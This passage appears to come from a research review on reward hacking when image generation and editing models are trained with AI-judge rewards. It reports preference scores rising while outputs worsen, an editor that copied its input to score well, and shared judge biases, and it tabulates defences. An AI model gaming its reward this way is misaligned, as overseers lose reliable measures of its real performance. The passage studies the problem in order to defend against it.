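Without the multimodal judge, both preference scores rose while the model became worse at drawing the requested objects. HPSv2 was part of the reward, so its rise is weak evidence of improvement. ImageReward was not used in training, yet it also gave this version the highest score, so an evaluator can miss the same failures as the reward even when it is a different model. Adding the judge raised the GenEval score above its starting point. Removing MANIQA or the two text-based scores while keeping the judge left the GenEval score below that point, at 0.254 and 0.225 respectively, so the benefit came from the combination, not the judge alone.

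A penalty for moving away from the original model limits another kind of damage, the loss of variety. For pictures generated from category names, Yuan and colleagues measured recall, the share of the variety in real photographs that the generated pictures cover. Recall fell from 0.46 to 0.40 with the penalty and to 0.32 without it. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, such a penalty worked much like stopping training early, reducing the damage without making the reward model more reliable.

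The table compares the defences. For multiplied criteria, the starting point is the better of the two weighted sums.

| Defence | Source | Result without and with it | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger judge, 7 to 32 billion | *UniWorld-V2* | GEdit-Bench 7.66 → 7.74 | AI judge |
| Larger judge, 8 to 32 billion | Zhao and colleagues | GEdit-Bench 7.69 → 7.65 | AI judge |
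| Judge trained for editing | Zhao and colleagues | GEdit-Bench 7.69 → 7.84 | AI judge |
| Multiplied criteria | Zhao and colleagues | GEdit-Bench 6.51 → 7.84 | AI judge |
| Separate questions | Sabour and colleagues | No figures | Their own observation |
| Rounding to three levels | Yuan and colleagues | No comparison | – |
| Second judge | Yuan and colleagues | GenEval 0.260 → 0.324 | Object detector |
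| Penalty for moving away | Yuan and colleagues | Recall 0.32 → 0.40 | Comparison with real photographs |

Multiplying the criteria had by far the largest effect, but it fixed a reward that had made the editor worse. Better judges produced much smaller gains. None of the comparisons includes repeated training runs.

The editing benchmarks use different AI judges from the ones that supplied the rewards. These judges exposed the copying editor at once because they scored instruction-following separately from picture quality. EditJudgeBias showed in tests that judges from different developers can share biases, so the benchmark judges might miss a subtler fault.

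Human checks would be the strongest safeguard, but these experiments included few. In *UniWorld-V2*, people evaluated only the final editors, not those trained with smaller judges. Zhao and colleagues had people grade edits to test the judge, but not to evaluate the editors trained with it. Neither project had people rate pictures from successive stages of training, so neither shows when the reward began to rise without a matching improvement in human opinion.
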